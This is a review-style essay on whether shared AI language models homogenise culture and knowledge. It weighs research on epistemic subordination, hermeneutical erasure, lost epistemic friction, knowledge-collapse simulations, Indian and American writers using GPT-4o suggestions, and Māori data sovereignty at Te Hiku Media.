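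The third step is weaker. Further training changes the same numbers in the model as the original training did, so it isn't clear why it could never change the default. Abiri and Towfigh give the example of Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers after Google instructed it to make its images diverse. This shows that a crude instruction can fail, but careful retraining might do better. One of the remedies they recommend is a new way of adjusting models to represent the full range of human values, which would be pointless if such adjustments could make only superficial changes.

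Rules about a model's outputs could also help. A regulator could require a model to answer medical questions as accurately in Swahili as in English, and leave the company to work out how. But this only works for questions with agreed answers. A regulator would struggle to specify the right mix of traditions for an answer about what parents owe their children.

### Concepts that fall out of use

Mollema is more concerned with what happens to a community's own concepts. He defines "generative hermeneutical erasure" as an injustice to people's ability to make sense of the world together, in which language models push non-Western ways of knowing to the statistical margins until their distinctive concepts disappear. ("Hermeneutical" means having to do with interpretation.)

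His main example comes from the Akan people of West Africa, who use the word *ntoro* for a spiritual inheritance that a father passes to his children. ChatGPT can define *ntoro*, but Mollema reports that it doesn't use the concept when someone simply asks how fatherhood shapes children. He doesn't think every user should get an Akan answer, but he worries that as Ghanaians take more of their questions to chatbots, they will encounter such concepts less often and eventually stop thinking with them.

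Mollema calls the example hypothetical, and he has no evidence that anyone has stopped using the word. Most English books about fatherhood leave it out too. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) say in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* that anyone who finds erasure in a system's output should specify, among other things, what is missing, what knowledge the output was supposed to reflect, and what a better output would look like. Mollema's example doesn't specify the last of these. A chatbot could perhaps ask where the user lives, or mention that cultures explain fatherhood differently.

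The philosopher José Medina uses "epistemic friction" to mean the productive tension between people who challenge one another's viewpoints. Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, argues that language models reduce this friction by smoothing over the misunderstandings that make people stop and explain themselves. Suppose a nurse tells her manager that she needs two weeks off for her uncle's funeral. The manager might ask why it takes so long and learn something about her family. If a writing assistant turns her message into a standard request for compassionate leave, the manager has no reason to ask.

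Abiri and Towfigh describe epistemic subordination as built into the model, and it can exist even while a community keeps all its concepts. Hermeneutical erasure happens when the community starts to lose those concepts. A loss of friction happens between people, who may keep their own concepts but no longer discover that others think differently. Even a model that represented Akan thought very accurately could cause this loss if it translated every unfamiliar idea into a familiar one.

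Ramsoomair considers the objection that better models will learn to preserve people's individual voices. She replies that people would still have fewer conversations without a machine in between. That is probably true, but some friction is worth removing. She describes how Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's Arabic post saying "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". People from minority groups also tend to do more of the explaining, and some would be glad of a tool that did part of it for them.

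### When copying makes a group less accurate

Independent judgment can make a group more accurate than its members. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a new road will reduce traffic. Each person judges correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. On average about 61 are right, and the number seldom falls below the 51 needed for a majority, so the group is right about 98% of the time.

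Now suppose they all copy a model that is right 90% of the time. Each person is right much more often than before, but the group is right only 90% of the time, because when the model is wrong, everyone is wrong together. The group loses accuracy even if only some people copy:

| People who copy the model, out of 101 | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 93% |
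| 30 or more | 90% |

Copying raises a person's accuracy from 60% to 90%, so it makes sense for each person to copy even when the group would be better off if fewer did.

Copying a model works better than voting if the model is accurate enough. If everyone copies a model that is right 99% of the time, the group is also right 99% of the time, slightly more often than when people judged for themselves. Copying also works better when people are bad at the question. If each person is right only 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, less often than a model that is right 90% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. Real people's errors aren't independent either, since many people read the same newspaper, which reduces the advantage of voting.

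Using several models helps too. If the 101 people split about equally among three models, each right 90% of the time and with independent errors, the majority is right about 97% of the time. With five such models, this rises to about 99%. The title of *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) makes a similar point. But companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models are likely to share some errors.

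The example assumes that everyone agrees on the question and that it has a right answer. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, worry more about losing the range of ways people describe a problem. One resident may see the road as a traffic issue and another as a threat to a burial ground. If everyone drafts their comments with similar models, the burial ground may not come up. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that rival newspapers can criticise each other's slant in public, whereas conversations with chatbots are private. They expect companies to build models that produce more original ideas for scientific research, but see less commercial pressure to do so for routine government, legal and office work.

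### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether a shared model makes people from different cultures write more alike. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about the writer's favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen group in each country saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, similar to the ones Gmail shows.

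The researchers measured how similar the texts were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A program trained to tell which country a writer came from was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, so the change went beyond Indians mentioning fewer Indian dishes and festivals. Texts by writers from the same country also became more alike.

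With AI, Indian writing moved towards unaided American writing more than American writing moved towards unaided Indian writing, though both effects were small. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. Most people ignored these suggestions. Among the Indians, 44% of those with AI wrote about an Indian public figure, compared with 54% of those without it, but the sample was so small that this difference could easily be due to chance. The descriptions changed too. One participant without AI wrote about worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, whereas one with AI described a festival "filled with happiness and warmth".

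The statistical tests make these results look more certain than they are. The researchers compared every Indian text with every American text on the same topic and counted each comparison as separate evidence, even though each text appears in dozens of them. About half of the Ind
participants' final text came from accepted suggestions, so much of the similarity may be GPT-4o's own phrasing. Nobody tested whether participants wrote differently once the suggestions stopped. The Indian participants also finished 35% faster with AI, and someone writing to an American boss may want to sound American. But unlike a chatbot, this assistant gave them no way to ask for Indian examples.

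### Are the models becoming more alike?

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, found that newer releases offered a wider range of claims for most of the models they tested, which gives less reason to worry that homogenisation is growing with each release. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, such as democracy or the Berlin Wall. They used software to split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and group together those with the same meaning.

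They scored a model's diversity as the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety as its output. If a model makes two claims equally often, it scores 2. If it makes one 90% of the time and the other 10%, it scores only about 1.4.

By this measure, models released between late 2022 and 2025 generally became more diverse, except for the Qwen family from China. The most diverse model, OpenAI's GPT-5, averaged 2,621, while the top pages of a Google search averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. Models gave more diverse answers when they could retrieve web pages. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, and Wright and colleagues suggest this is because larger models memorise more.

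The search score came from up to 40 pages per topic, but hardly anyone reads that many. Someone who would have opened one page might encounter more claims by asking a chatbot two questions. False claims also count toward the score, so a more diverse set of claims isn't necessarily better. These results are therefore better evidence of what models can supply than of what people learn.

The comparison between countries gives more support to Abiri and Towfigh. For eight countries, Wright and colleagues checked how well the models' claims matched Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The models reflected the English version significantly more for five countries and the local version significantly more for none. All the topics had reasonably good English Wikipedia articles, so the study provides little evidence about communities that English speakers have barely written about.

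### Knowledge collapse

Knowledge collapse would affect people, unlike model collapse, which affects AI models. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people, and of what they think is available and useful. People's perceptions matter because even an archive open to everyone is useless if nobody thinks it is worth visiting.

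Peterson built a simulation in which 25 people try to learn about the world over 100 rounds. He represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails.

1. In each round, everyone chooses whether to learn the traditional way, learn more cheaply from AI, or not learn at all.
2. Traditional learning can turn up something from anywhere on the curve. AI supplies only things from the middle.
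3. Whatever people learn becomes public, and the 100 most recent discoveries make up what society believes.
4. People earn more if their discovery brings public belief closer to the truth, and they gradually learn which method pays better.
5. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes the existing range of public belief as all there is to know.

He measured the distance between public belief and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.09 when AI cost as much as traditional learning, 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when AI was half the price.

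These results depend heavily on the second and fifth steps. The default AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, about 45% of an ordinary bell curve. When Peterson let it cover everything within two standard deviations, or about 95%, the harm was minimal. Without new generations, the tails thinned but the problem didn't keep getting worse. People also did better when they noticed sooner that rare knowledge had become valuable. Peterson says the curve is a metaphor, so the distances can't predict how much any real society would lose.

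He also asked two small, now very old models to list twenty languages, a hundred times each. Italian appeared 508 times and a sign language once, although about as many people use sign languages as speak Italian. Current AI can also make rare knowledge easier to reach, for example by transcribing old handwriting, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often get obscure facts wrong without being correspondingly less confident about them.

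A newer economic model, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, examines the effort people put into learning rather than the range of information AI supplies. When people work something out for themselves, they also add a little to what their community knows. AI that gives them good personal recommendations leaves them much less reason to make that effort. According to MIT's summary, modestly accurate AI can leave society better off, but very accurate AI can do more harm than good. If shared knowledge falls below a threshold, people have less reason to learn, and knowledge and learning decline together.

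*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) takes this risk seriously but points out that the collapse depends on how much people reduce their effort, which the economists didn't measure. It also doubts their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. The 2026 proofs show that this assumption is false, at least in mathematics. It may be closer to the truth for a village's knowledge of its own river, because someone has to observe the river to gain that knowledge.

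### Translation and small languages

A shared model can also help small communities. It can explain English articles to people who can't read them, and it lets English speakers read a Swahili newspaper article that no publisher would have paid to translate. If neither group could read the other's writing before, it would be odd to say the model had displaced anything.

The help is uneven across languages. Abiri and Towfigh cite a test in which the best models got about 70% of questions right in English and 40% in languages such as Swahili. Their footnote on the same test gives a smaller gap, 80.7% in English and 57.0% in Yoruba. Companies have released much stronger models since, which may have narrowed the gap. Even perfect translation might not keep a language alive, because young people who can do everything in English with a chatbot's help may have less reason to use their grandparents'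 language. Nobody has yet measured whether this happens.

Abiri and Towfigh think minorities will never be able to build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars and needs more text than most small languages have. They are probably right about the most powerful models, but communities can instead train an existing open model further on their own texts. Abiri and Towfigh also describe a design in which a large model queries smaller ones, each trained on one community's knowledge.

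Another proposal they cite uses existing models to write the missing training text, but that text may describe a community's culture as the majority sees it. A project on Indian languages reduces this risk by having people from each community review the text. Mollema also points to models built for particular countries or languages, including GPT-NL in the Netherlands and others in Chile, Sweden and South-East Asia. A national model could still marginalise minorities, such as Frisian speakers in the Netherlands.

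### Models and data under a community's control

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built a narrower tool for its own community's language. In 2018 it asked people to record themselves reading Māori phrases aloud, and collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used that speech to build software that turns spoken Māori into text, which helps it transcribe its archival recordings of older native speakers.

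The software makes the community's own records easier to search, and Māori people decide what it is for. It can't replace a general chatbot, because it doesn't answer questions or write essays, but it is evidence against the idea that AI inevitably pushes small languages aside.

Te Hiku Media's licence for the recordings requires that uses of the data benefit Māori. It is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. The licence puts into practice Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern the collection and use of data about their people, languages and lands. Supporters argue that open data mostly benefits whoever has the most computers. Vallor's complaint that companies sell publicly funded research back to the public would also apply to freely available recordings.

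Data sovereignty directly addresses the loss of secrecy and benefits that copying can cause. It also gives a community bargaining power, because a company that wants good Māori data has to ask for it. But a licence can't recover what companies have already copied. OpenAI trained Whisper, its 2022 speech-recognition model, on internet audio that included more than a thousand hours labelled as Māori.

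Someone also has to speak for the community. Elders may want to keep a story private while younger members want it in a language app, and a people spread across several countries may have no institution that can decide. Te Hiku Media already had a radio audience, an archive and technical staff, which many small language communities lack.

Withholding data also has drawbacks. If a community keeps its best recordings and texts out of general models, those models will probably remain worse at its language, and many of its members will use them anyway. The community could license some material for general use, such as news and schoolbooks, and keep ceremonies and family histories under its own control. It would then have to check whether the companies kept to the terms, which is difficult when nobody can trace a model's answer to a particular recording.
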